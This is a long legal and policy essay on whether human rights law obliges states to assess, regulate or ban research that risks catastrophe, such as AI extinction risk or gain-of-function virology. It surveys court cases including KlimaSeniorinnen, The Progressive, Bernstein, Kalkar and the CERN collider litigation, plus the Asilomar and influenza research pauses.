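In *General comment No. 36*, the UN Human Rights Committee says that states should "pay due regard to the precautionary approach", in a paragraph about the environment, climate change and unsustainable development. The wording is rather mild, but Druzin and colleagues describe the passage as perhaps the most significant statement in the document. The Committee's records show that an earlier draft asked states only to "take due note" of the approach.

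They also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which people from low-lying islands complained about rising seas, as evidence that a state may have a duty to act on a threat 10 to 15 years away. But most of the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because those years left Australia time to protect the islanders. A government could also argue that it still has time to act on AI, although this would be less convincing if the technology might become uncontrollable before regulators could respond.

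The European Court of Human Rights' January 2025 judgment in *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* gives better support for a legal duty to prevent catastrophe. For decades, people had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste on private land near Naples, which *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters* (Heri 2025) links to organized crime. Italy argued that the residents could not prove that the waste had caused their particular illnesses. The court found a "sufficiently serious, genuine, ascertainable and imminent" risk to life, and held that the state had a duty to protect the residents even though the exact effects on each person were uncertain.

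Stefano Zirulia explains in *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the Court had previously applied the right to life to environmental hazards only when the cause of death was obvious or the danger was imminent. This time, studies showing more disease and early death across the exposed population were enough. Applying the precautionary principle, the Court also held that Italy's duty had begun in the 1990s, before the evidence was well established.

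This makes precaution part of the European right to life, at least for pollution. It does not settle whether the same applies to human extinction. Everyone agreed that toxic waste could kill people, but they did not know how many or which ones. Druzin and colleagues themselves, by contrast, place extinction by AI among the risks whose existence scientists dispute. Research on dangerous viruses is closer to the Italian case, because laboratory infections have happened many times and scientists disagree mainly about how often they will happen and how far they would spread.

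A government cannot avoid the duty by failing to investigate, because the test includes what it ought to have known. *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* argues that deciding what a state ought to have known is partly a value judgement, which depends on how much a court can reasonably expect of the state and on whether action would have prevented the harm. Zirulia reports that in the Italian case the authorities had not even established which areas were polluted. A state that licenses a virology laboratory without asking how its viruses might escape would be in a similar position. It would have to investigate that risk, though it might not yet have to close the laboratory.

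### What the climate rulings add

The climate cases show how courts apply these duties to a danger that is global, gradual and caused by many countries. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women who said that heatwaves endangered them and that their government was doing too little about climate change. The Court held that states must adopt and apply rules capable of reducing the present and potentially irreversible future effects of climate change, with targets and timetables for cutting emissions.

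Switzerland could not use its small share of world emissions as an excuse. The association had to prove only that reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm, not that a better policy would have prevented it. Both points would help anyone challenging a national AI policy, since no government could remove the danger alone and each could say that its own rules would make no difference.

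The harm in KlimaSeniorinnen was well established. The Court relied on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which represent an unusually broad scientific consensus, and governments had formally accepted the danger in treaties. Nothing comparable exists for extinction by AI or for a pandemic that starts in a laboratory. The judges also tailored their approach to climate change. They found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, but did not decide whether it had also violated the right to life.

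The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 2025 concerned duties between states. The judges unanimously found that customary law requires every state to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate. They called the standard stringent because the threat is serious. States owe this duty to the international community as a whole, so a country can object to a breach even if it suffers no special damage.

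Advisory opinions are not binding, though governments and courts take them seriously. The ICJ also relied on the climate panel's findings, and its opinion is about environmental harm. A modified virus that wiped out wild birds in several countries would fall under the opinion more easily than one that infected only people. Lawyers could try to extend the rule using the ICJ's 1949 judgment in the *Corfu Channel* case, which held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in its waters. The principle that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights applies beyond the environment, but only when the state knows about the use.

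### People in other countries

A virus that leaks from a laboratory in one country could kill people in others. The UN Human Rights Committee says that states must control activities on their territory, including those of companies based there, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life of people elsewhere. A state's human rights duties abroad have usually depended on whether it controls a place or a person, for example through military occupation or detention. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that the committee refers instead to control over a person's enjoyment of the right to life, which arguably widens the test. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar view of cross-border environmental damage in 2017.

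The European Court of Human Rights has refused to extend a state's duty to people living in other countries. On the day it ruled for KlimaSeniorinnen, it rejected a complaint by six young people from Portugal against 32 other countries because the applicants were not within those countries' jurisdiction. On this approach, a person in Lisbon could not use the European Convention to complain against Germany about a laboratory in Berlin.

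The disagreement affects how much protection a government has to pay for, even when a disaster would threaten its own residents along with the rest of humanity. Suppose a country of 10 million people has a laboratory with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year at home and about 80,000 worldwide. A government that counted only its own residents might reasonably reject an expensive safety system that would clearly be worth the cost if everyone were counted.

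### Protection from harmful science

Donders and Plozza (2023), in *Look before you leap*, derive a similar duty from the argument that Article 15 of the ICESCR also protects people from harmful science. They conclude that states must try to prevent such harm. The covenant's drafters were aware of the dangers of science after a war that had included atomic bombs and experiments on prisoners. If the argument is correct, a state that fails to control dangerous research may violate the right to science itself, and states may sometimes have to limit scientists' freedom in order to respect that right as a whole.

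Donders and Plozza combine due diligence with precaution to work out what the state must do. Due diligence is a standard of conduct, which a state meets by doing what it reasonably can to prevent harm, even if some harm still occurs. What is reasonable depends on how foreseeable and severe the harm is, how much control the state has and which other rights are at stake. Under precaution, the duty begins when there are plausible signs of serious danger, even without scientific certainty. International judges had already called precaution an "integral part" of due diligence in the seabed mining opinion.

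Any resulting limit on research must still pass the usual tests of necessity and proportionality. Donders and Plozza would divide the burden of proof. The state would have to justify its restriction, and researchers who want to proceed would have to show that the possible harm is within acceptable limits. In a dispute about a contagious bird flu virus, for instance, the ministry might have to explain why better seals would not be enough, while the laboratory would have to produce evidence of its safety record. This division is sensible when the laboratory has most of the information, but it becomes unfair if officials can demand proof that nothing will ever go wrong.

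The article was published when Donders was a member of the UN Human Rights Committee, but it does not represent the committee's view. *Anticipatory duties under the human right to science and international biomedical law* (2023) is more cautious and describes the duty to regulate against harmful science as "still emerging". It calls it surprising that *General comment No. 25*, the main UN interpretation of the right to science, does not mention such a duty and focuses on protecting people from pseudo-science. An earlier general comment had said that states should prevent uses of science contrary to human rights.

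*General comment No. 25* also applies precaution more readily to the use of scientific results than to research itself, as the passage quoted by Donders and Plozza shows. That distinction works for a new medicine, which a state can keep off the market while scientists continue to study it, but it works badly when the experiment itself could start a pandemic. The United States has not ratified the ICESCR, so a duty based on the covenant's right to science would bind China but not the United States.

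### People not yet born

*General comment No. 36* mentions the ability of "present and future generations" to enjoy the right to life. It does not specify whether people who do not yet exist have rights that a court could enforce, and judges have been reluctant to hold that they do. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court said that states' obligations under the Convention extend to people now alive, but it considered the burden on later generations when assessing Swiss policy.

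Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a similar position in 2021. It found part of the country's climate law unconstitutional because the law left too many of the emission cuts until after 2030. The court based its ruling on the freedom of the young people who had brought the case. It held that the state has a duty to protect future generations, but that people not yet born do not hold constitutional rights.

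The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which a group of experts adopted in 2023, go much further. They maintain that human rights treaties do not limit rights to the present time and call for strong precaution where conduct threatens irreversible harm to the Earth's ability to sustain human life. The principles are not binding, but they may influence judges, as the Limburg Principles have influenced readings of the ICESCR. Governments have been more careful. The Declaration on Future Generations, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024, promises to safeguard the "needs and interests" of future generations but avoids giving them rights.

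Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ possible future lives therefore adds little to a right-to-life claim today. The claim would have to be based on the 8 billion people already alive, and their number is enough to make a serious risk of extinction a legal issue.

### A duty to ban, to regulate or to assess

The duty to assess risks has the firmest legal basis. It follows from the rule that states are responsible for what they ought to have known, so it doesn't depend on whether precaution is a general principle of law. It also interferes little with research. A government that doubts AI could cause extinction still has reason to investigate when many leading researchers say it might, because otherwise it cannot show that its doubts are reasonable.

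States must also regulate activities they know to be dangerous. For a laboratory that handles potential pandemic viruses, this means licences, inspections, staff rules and some information for the public. The duty is strongest in Europe, where a court can enforce it. The case for regulating AI is strong where there is good evidence that a system could help someone kill many people, and weaker where the only danger is disputed. Druzin and colleagues do not specify what form regulation should take, and human rights courts usually leave that choice to governments. A state might satisfy the duty with mandatory testing and reporting, without stopping any research.

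The clearest duty to ban concerns weapons. The UN Human Rights Committee says that states must not develop weapons of mass destruction and must prevent others from acquiring them. It also says that nobody should develop autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement unless it has been established that their use would be lawful. None of the rulings described here required a ban on civilian research. *Anticipatory duties under the human right to science and international biomedical law* argues that human rights law does not automatically prohibit editing genes that children inherit, because international law does not presume limits on what states may do.

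A duty to ban a civilian experiment could still arise. In *Öneryıldız*, the European Court of Human Rights required measures that were "necessary and sufficient" to protect people from a danger the authorities knew about. If a government knew that an experiment created a serious risk of a pandemic and that no safeguard would reduce it enough, stopping the experiment might be the only sufficient measure. If better seals would be enough, the duty would be to require them. Because due diligence is judged by what the state did, a state that had investigated carefully and imposed reasonable safeguards would not have broken the law merely because the virus escaped.

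## How courts have ruled on dangerous research and publication

Disputes about dangerous science usually reach court in one of two ways. A government tries to stop a publication and the author objects, or a citizen asks a court to stop an activity that the government allows. Judges have more often ruled on which side had the burden of proof and whether it met that burden, and have seldom decided how dangerous the work was.

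### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, finished an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish it, and an editor sent a copy to the US Department of Energy to check the technical details. The department replied that much of the article was secret under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers all data on the design of nuclear weapons. Officials offered to help rewrite the secret passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

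A prior restraint is an order that forbids publication in advance. US courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, so the government had to show that this case was different.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the trial judge, Robert Warren, accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he found that it contained vital concepts that were not public and could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. Only five countries then had a hydrogen bomb. The magazine's supporters argued that others would get it eventually. Warren answered that time can matter a great deal, and gave the example of Hitler's rockets, which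 came too late to change the outcome of the Second World War.

Warren based his decision mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously harm press freedom, but someone could later correct the error. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He offered the parties mediation, and when that failed he issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the technical passages.

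This reasoning resembles the maximin rule that Sunstein discusses and has the same weakness, because Warren compared two terrible outcomes without estimating how likely either was. He had found only that the article might speed up another country's weapons programme, and much more would have to go wrong before that led to annihilation. The argument also works only if an injunction can keep the information secret.

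In May 1979 a researcher working for the defence found a government report containing much of the article's information on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, where the United States had designed its first nuclear weapons. Officials had declassified the report by mistake. Judge Warren heard the magazine's new arguments in a closed hearing in June and refused to lift the injunction. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer, that described the hydrogen bomb's design. The government then dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November, as MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts.

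The injunction therefore lasted about six months, and no higher court ruled on it. Bostrom's warning about clumsy secrecy applies here, because by suing, the government told the world that Morland's description was worth suppressing. India and North Korea have since announced hydrogen bomb tests, but there is no public evidence that the article helped either country.

### Computer code as speech

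A computer program can both explain an idea and carry it out. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The US government treated encryption software as a munition, so he needed an export licence to post it online, where people abroad could read it. He sued in 1995, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint on speech.

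In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel sided with Bernstein. They reasoned that cryptographers exchange ideas in source code, the form of a program that people write and read, much as mathematicians do in equations. The code was therefore protected speech, even though a computer could also run it. The majority also objected that the export licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and offered no prompt review by a court. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way to make a machine do something.

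The panel did not hold that all software is speech or that the government could never control encryption. A licensing scheme with clear criteria, short deadlines and access to a court might have survived. A government can meet these conditions and still review papers on dangerous research before publication.

The ruling in Bernstein's favor is not a binding precedent, although people often cite it as one. The appeals court withdrew it within five months so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, the rehearing never took place, and a trial judge dismissed the suit in 2003 after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

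In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third agreed but still upheld an order forbidding a website to post a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed, so it needed only a weaker justification.

Virologists read and discuss genetic sequences much as programmers read and discuss code, but a machine can turn a sequence into DNA. A court following the reasoning in *Corley* could accept that a sequence is speech and still allow a narrow restriction on releasing it. The trained weights of an AI model have a weaker claim to protection than code or genetic sequences, because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument.

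### An export licence for a manuscript

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, led a team that modified a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Before he could send the manuscript to the American journal *Science*, the Dutch government told him he needed an export licence, because EU rules on dual-use goods cover the know-how for producing dangerous pathogens. He applied under protest, received the licence in April 2012 and published the paper that June. Erasmus went to court to establish that he had not needed a licence.

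The EU rules exempt information already in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which they define as work aimed mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles and not primarily at a practical goal. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem decided that neither exemption applied. The court treated making the virus airborne as a practical goal and found that the manuscript went beyond what was already public. It read both exemptions narrowly because the rules exist to prevent the spread of weapons.

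The distinction between basic and practical research is hard to apply to Fouchier's experiment. His team had to make the virus airborne to learn which mutations allow it to spread, so the experiment had a practical goal and also answered a basic question. If every experiment that makes something counts as practical, much of laboratory biology falls outside the exemption.

In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside without deciding whether the manuscript had needed a licence. The judges reasoned that Erasmus had nothing left to gain from the case because it already had its licence. Dutch scientists may therefore be unable to challenge the rule once they obey it and get a licence, and they risk prosecution if they ignore it to create a test case.

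### Doing research under US law

Morland and Bernstein could invoke the First Amendment because they wanted to communicate something. An American scientist who wants to do an experiment has much less protection. The Supreme Court has never recognized a constitutional right to do research. In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923) it listed acquiring "useful knowledge" among the liberties the Constitution protects, and it has since praised academic freedom, but those cases were not about experiments. In *Wynn v. Scott* (1978), a case about a state ban on fetal experiments, a federal court in Illinois found that medical researchers had no fundamental right to perform them.

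Some scholars, including the lawyer John Robertson in the 1970s, have argued that freedom to publish results is worth little if the government can forbid scientists to obtain them. The argument is strongest when legislators ban an experiment because they fear what people might conclude from it. A court would probably treat such a ban as an attack on ideas and demand a very good reason for it. But it would probably treat a ban adopted because a virus might escape as an ordinary safety law, and uphold it if it had any rational basis.

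Congress could ban experiments that increase bird flu's contagiousness much more easily than it could ban publishing the method. This suits the prevention of accidents, where the danger comes from making the virus, better than the prevention of misuse, where the published method may be the greater threat. Germany's constitution protects both the experiment and the paper, so the state has to justify restricting either.

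American researchers have had more success against vague laws. Several federal courts have struck down state bans on fetal experimentation because doctors could not tell where treatment ended and experimentation began. Researchers have little legal protection when the government refuses to fund their work. The Supreme Court held in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) that the government may choose which activities it pays for. In 2013, however, the Court limited the government's power to use grants to control what recipients say outside the funded project.

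### Kalkar and residual risk

In December 1972 German authorities issued the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder produces more plutonium than it uses, and plutonium is highly toxic and usable in bombs. A farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued. The appeals court doubted that parliament had given officials clear enough instructions for such a dangerous technology and referred the question to the constitutional court.

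In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a law that required builders of nuclear plants to take every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology. The judges found this precise enough because they thought rigid safety rules would soon fall behind the science, whereas a general standard would become stricter as knowledge improved. They held that Parliament had to make the basic decision to allow nuclear power and had done so, but that it might have to reconsider if new developments called that decision into question.

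The judgment is best known for its treatment of residual risk, the chance of harm that remains after the state has required every precaution that current knowledge supports. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted a law that let officials license a reactor even though nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty. Its condition was that the probability of an accident be as low as possible, and lower still for more serious kinds of harm. The court held that citizens have to bear the uncertainty that human knowledge cannot eliminate.

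This approach sets no numerical limit on risk, so it can't determine whether a one in a million chance of a meltdown is acceptable. The judges left that decision to officials and said that courts had no legal criteria for replacing a political judgement about an uncertain future with their own. In the 1980s, builders finished the reactor the farmer had opposed, but it never operated because the state government would not license it. The federal government abandoned it in 1991.

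### What someone who fears a disaster must show

The Large Hadron Collider, which belongs to the European particle physics laboratory CERN, smashes protons together at very high energy in a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva. Some people feared that it might create a tiny black hole that would grow until it swallowed the Earth. A German woman living in Zurich believed that, in the worst case, the planet had less than five years left. She asked the German courts to make Germany, a member of CERN, press for a limit on the collider's energy until experiments or observations had disproved the danger.

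The lower courts rejected her request, and so did the constitutional court (Bundesverfassungsgericht). Its *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2010), an order declining to take her case, begins with principles that seem to favour her. The greater the possible harm to life, the less likely it needs to be before the state must act. A disaster of apocalyptic size must be "practically excluded" according to the state of science and technology. If experts are seriously discussing such a disaster, or cannot completely rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions and must not take part in the activity that creates the risk.

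She lost because the judges also required her to show that there was a danger. Citing isolated warnings and demanding that the government refute them was not enough. A complainant has to address the counterarguments at a reasonable scientific level, and may not rely on assumptions that contradict well-established knowledge or invent a chain of causes that nobody can check independently. By her own account, some of the ideas she relied on, such as an "atto-quasar", had not appeared in any scientific publication.

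The judges applied these requirements despite the size of the feared disaster, reasoning that otherwise anyone could stop any research project by predicting something terrible enough. This is a good answer to the problem of fanaticism, because a court doesn't have to weigh a tiny probability of the Earth's destruction if the complainant has given it no reason to think the probability is above zero. The Bundesverfassungsgericht distinguished Kalkar on this point, since everyone in that case accepted that plutonium was deadly and the dispute was only over whether engineers could control it.

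The government still had to use the available sources of knowledge and carry out an expert risk analysis, though courts should not make these demands so heavy that they stifle research. Courts may check whether the government did this but may not settle the scientific dispute themselves. Most scientists who had studied the matter considered the disaster impossible, and even the minority claimed only that nobody had disproved it.

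These principles are hard to reconcile completely. The state must act if experts cannot fully rule out an apocalypse, but it may ignore a minority whose theory the majority cannot disprove. The outcome therefore depends largely on when a minority view becomes a reasonable doubt, and the order gives only general criteria for deciding this. A published paper with a testable mechanism would presumably be much more likely to raise such a doubt than the atto-quasar theory.

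The woman continued her main lawsuit and lost in a higher administrative court in Münster in 2012. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports that the ruling relied on CERN's own safety reports of 2003 and 2008. The collider has operated at high energy for well over five years, so her worst case was wrong.

### Limiting research before the danger is proven

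Nine months after the CERN order, the same constitutional court considered how far parliament may restrict research. The state of Saxony-Anhalt had challenged a law on genetically modified organisms. The law required anyone planning a field trial to report it to a national register at least three working days in advance. The register published the exact location online but not the person's name. Users of modified crops also had to take precautions to stop the crops spreading, and could owe compensation if neighbouring farms suffered.

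Saxony-Anhalt argued that the threat of liability would make field trials difficult or impossible for universities, and that the register would help vandals find the fields. The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) upheld the whole law. The court held that parliament had "a particular duty of care", partly for the sake of future generations, because science had not conclusively established the long-term effects. It also held that parliament did not need scientific proof that the organisms were harmful.

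The judges thought the reporting duty restricted freedom of research only slightly, and that the interests it protected easily justified this. They called the publication of personal data a serious interference. But activists had destroyed crops before the register existed, and the judges thought the police and the criminal law should deal with them. They also considered informing the public a legitimate aim in its own right.

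The judges may have underestimated the combined burden on scientists, who faced publicity, possible vandalism and liability for accidental spread. Within a few years, field trials in Germany had almost stopped. The law may have contributed, but public hostility to genetically modified crops was already strong.

Together, the CERN and genetic engineering decisions allow the German parliament to restrict research whose dangers are uncertain, or to permit it if parliament has assessed the danger responsibly. Researchers who want fewer precautions and citizens who want more will therefore usually have to persuade parliament.

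### Neighbours of Swiss nuclear plants

Two cases before the European Court of Human Rights concerned whether people could bring their fears before a judge. Swiss residents near the Mühleberg nuclear plant objected to the renewal of its licence, claiming that the plant had serious design faults. Under Swiss law at the time, the federal government decided on such objections, and nobody could appeal its decisions to a court. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees access to a court, but only in disputes that directly affect a person's civil rights.

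In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), the Court ruled against the residents by twelve votes to eight. It found that they had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent, so the link to their right to physical safety was too weak. The dissenting judges asked whether people would have to suffer radiation before they could go to court.

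The neighbours of another Swiss plant, Beznau, brought an expert report to support their claims. The Court rejected their case too, by twelve votes to five, in *Athanassoglou v. Switzerland* (2000). It thought they were really objecting to nuclear power in general, and that each country should decide about nuclear power democratically.

The dissenters' point is strong. A reactor accident, like a laboratory leak, is rarely imminent until something has already gone wrong, and people who need a hearing to obtain evidence of the danger can't easily provide that evidence to get one. The Court has since become more generous. In the 2024 *KlimaSeniorinnen* case, it held that Switzerland had wrongly denied the association of older women access to a court, although the harm from climate change was much better established than a defect at Mühleberg.

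### The collider in American courts

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop US agencies from supporting the Large Hadron Collider until they had studied its safety. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a study before any "major federal action" that could significantly affect the environment. Opponents in Europe turned to the European Court of Human Rights. *Courts weigh subatomic doomsday claims against CERN* (Physics Today, 2008) noted a week before the collider started that neither court was willing to delay it.

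The judge in Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* that September. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction costs and did not control the machine, so its contribution was not a major federal action. In 2010 an appeals court added that Sancho had shown only a speculative fear and that an order against the US government would not stop a collider in Europe. Neither court had to consider whether the collider was safe.

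Experiments run by US agencies can be just as hard to challenge. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, explains that the government is immune from most lawsuits unless it consents to them. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people claim compensation for negligence, but it excludes policy choices and doesn't let courts stop an experiment in advance. The Administrative Procedure Act, from the same year, deals mainly with how agencies make rules and decide individual cases. Neither law was written with large government laboratories in mind. Agencies often regulate private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of a single death, but they decide for themselves what risks their own experiments may impose on everyone.

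Opponents of research have occasionally won in court by challenging a missing or careless risk assessment. In 1984 a federal judge stopped University of California scientists from spraying potato plants with bacteria modified to reduce frost damage. An appeals court upheld that part of the order in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) because the National Institutes of Health had approved the trial without properly considering how the bacteria might spread. In 2007 the highest court in Massachusetts faulted the state's approval of an environmental report on a high-security laboratory in Boston because the report had not analysed the release of a contagious pathogen.

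Both projects went ahead after further review. The plaintiffs had to prove only that officials had failed to examine the possibility of a disaster, not that one was likely. Such challenges have become harder since 2025, when the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' environmental reviews.

### Judging the people behind the safety report

Judges often avoid the science because they feel unable to assess it. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, argues that judges can examine how a safety assessment was produced without deciding whether its physics is correct. A judge would ask who wrote it, who employed them, what they stood to lose and how open their field is to criticism. The judge would also consider how many assumptions the argument depends on, since each one is another place where bias can enter. The judge could also compare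 what experts say about their own experiment with what they say about risks elsewhere.

Johnson finds several reasons for doubt in the collider's history. In 1999 physicists declared that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 others showed that this one might. A CERN report in 2003 concluded that any black holes would evaporate at once. After a prominent theorist questioned this, CERN commissioned a new argument based on astronomy. All five members of the 2008 safety review group worked in CERN's theory division, and one had co-written the main paper the group relied on. John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on the safety review, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion".

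He also applies the comparison to Lisa Randall, a physicist who supports the collider. In writing about the financial crisis, she warned that experts have conflicts of interest and ignore unlikely events. But she was willing to rely on experts about the collider, and admitted she did not quite know how to resolve the tension.

Johnson does not claim that any of this makes the collider dangerous. The changes of argument can also be seen as a credit to CERN, which commissioned new work when the old reasoning came into doubt. The strongest evidence of safety was that cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years, in collisions at least as energetic as the collider's, without destroying it. The argument's simplicity counts in its favour on Johnson's test. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass quickly through the Earth, whereas one made in the collider might move slowly enough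 to stay. Physicists therefore pointed to very dense stars, which would trap black holes made by cosmic rays and yet still exist. A judge could follow these steps and see where each new assumption comes in without checking the equations.

The method is less useful for deciding whether to stop an experiment. Almost every experiment at the frontier of physics has a complicated safety case written by insiders, because few other people understand the subject. If those features were enough to justify an injunction, courts would have to stop safe and dangerous experiments alike. They are a better reason to order an independent review, as the American courts in effect did with the frost bacteria. For an experiment with a contagious virus, a court could appoint epidemiologists and biosafety specialists with no connection to the laboratory. Finding independent reviewers for the collider would have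 been much harder, because about half the world's particle physicists use CERN for their research.

Johnson's approach would also have changed the German case. The constitutional court was reassured that most scientists who had examined the question saw no danger. Johnson would first ask how many of them had a personal interest in the answer. That is a reasonable question, and a judge can ask it without taking sides in the scientific dispute over black holes.

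### Who tends to win

Courts usually sided with the government in these cases. Judges in Wisconsin and Haarlem accepted its reasons for controlling a publication, and judges in Karlsruhe, Strasbourg and Hawaii accepted its reasons for allowing a reactor or a collider. Governments lost when their procedures were poor, as with the encryption licences, the frost bacteria and the Boston laboratory. This suggests that a state can have some confidence that courts will uphold its decision to restrict or permit research if it has a clear law, a documented assessment and a way for people to challenge the decision.

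That conclusion rests on about ten disputes in a few rich democracies, most decided before 2016. The courts applied different laws, and the Swiss cases and Kalkar concerned power plants, not laboratory experiments. Three of the best-known rulings have little or no authority as precedents, because the government dropped the case against *The Progressive* and higher courts withdrew or set aside the *Bernstein* and Haarlem decisions. Disputes that end in a quiet compromise between a scientist and an official never lead to a judgment.

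The people who tried to stop the collider also had unusually weak evidence, so their defeats are a poor guide to how a court would treat a well-supported warning. The German judges indicated that they would treat such a warning quite differently. A neighbour who could use records of past laboratory infections to show that a particular experiment might start a pandemic would have a much stronger case than the woman in Zurich.

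## Case histories from biology: moratoria, funding pauses and review

Scientists, journals and funding agencies settle most disputes over dangerous biology without going to court, often under rules they write as they go along. The records of these episodes are good evidence about procedures, because they show who could stop the work, for how long, and whether anyone could tell which experiments the rules covered. Since a pandemic from any particular laboratory is unlikely in a given year, the absence of one is weak evidence that a restriction worked, which makes these episodes a poor guide to safety.

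### Asilomar and the first voluntary halt

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a human gut bacterium, but dropped the plan after colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, writing as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

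The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with a few lawyers and a group of journalists present. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments likely to be more dangerous. The precautions included better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists thought a small group of experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, should not go ahead yet. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these voluntary recommendations into guidelines that scientists had to follow to receive its funding.

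James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but opposed restrictions at Asilomar and later called the halt a mistake. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that flexible advice would become law. Other critics thought the process favored research too much, since nearly everyone with a say wanted to do the experiments, and the organizers had left biological weapons off the agenda.

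The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested that second complaint. In July 1976 its council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a panel of residents, most without scientific training, studied the guidelines. About seven months later the council let the work go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The residents had no stake in the research and reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, which suggests that self-interest had not badly distorted the Asilomar recommendations.

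NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years, as researchers found no special hazard. Most of the experiments were probably never very dangerous, though the precautions may have prevented an accident. Asilomar also had advantages that later disputes lacked. Few laboratories could do the work, little money depended on it, and the halt came before any laboratory had a dangerous organism.

The guidelines have long outlasted the fears that prompted them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them after nearly 50 years with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove red tape for low-risk research. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and NIH was still considering the draft in late November.

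### The influenza papers

In 2011 Fouchier's laboratory and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin submitted their papers on bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether the journals should publish them. The board had existed since 2005 and had written the official definition of dual-use research of concern. Imperiale and Casadevall both served on the board for its first nine years. In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018), they write that it probably had not anticipated what a problematic paper would look like before it saw these two.

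In December 2011 the board asked the authors and journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board could only advise, and the cuts proved impractical. A presidential directive from 1985 treats the results of fundamental research as either open or classified. The government could hardly classify experiments done in ordinary university laboratories, and no system existed for sending the full text only to people with a good reason to see it. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in Malta months earlier.

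In February 2012 WHO convened a meeting, attended mostly by influenza specialists, that favoured full publication. In March the board considered revised manuscripts and changed its advice, supporting publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared within three months, Fouchier's after he obtained the export licence that he later disputed in court.

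In January 2012 the researchers began a voluntary halt to give governments and the public time to discuss the work. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the halt lasted a year. When they ended it, they asked colleagues in countries that had not yet set conditions for the research, including the United States, to keep waiting. The US government released two new policies the following month, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The halt therefore served its stated purpose. But unlike the halt before Asilomar, it began after the decisive experiments were over, so it could only delay later ones.

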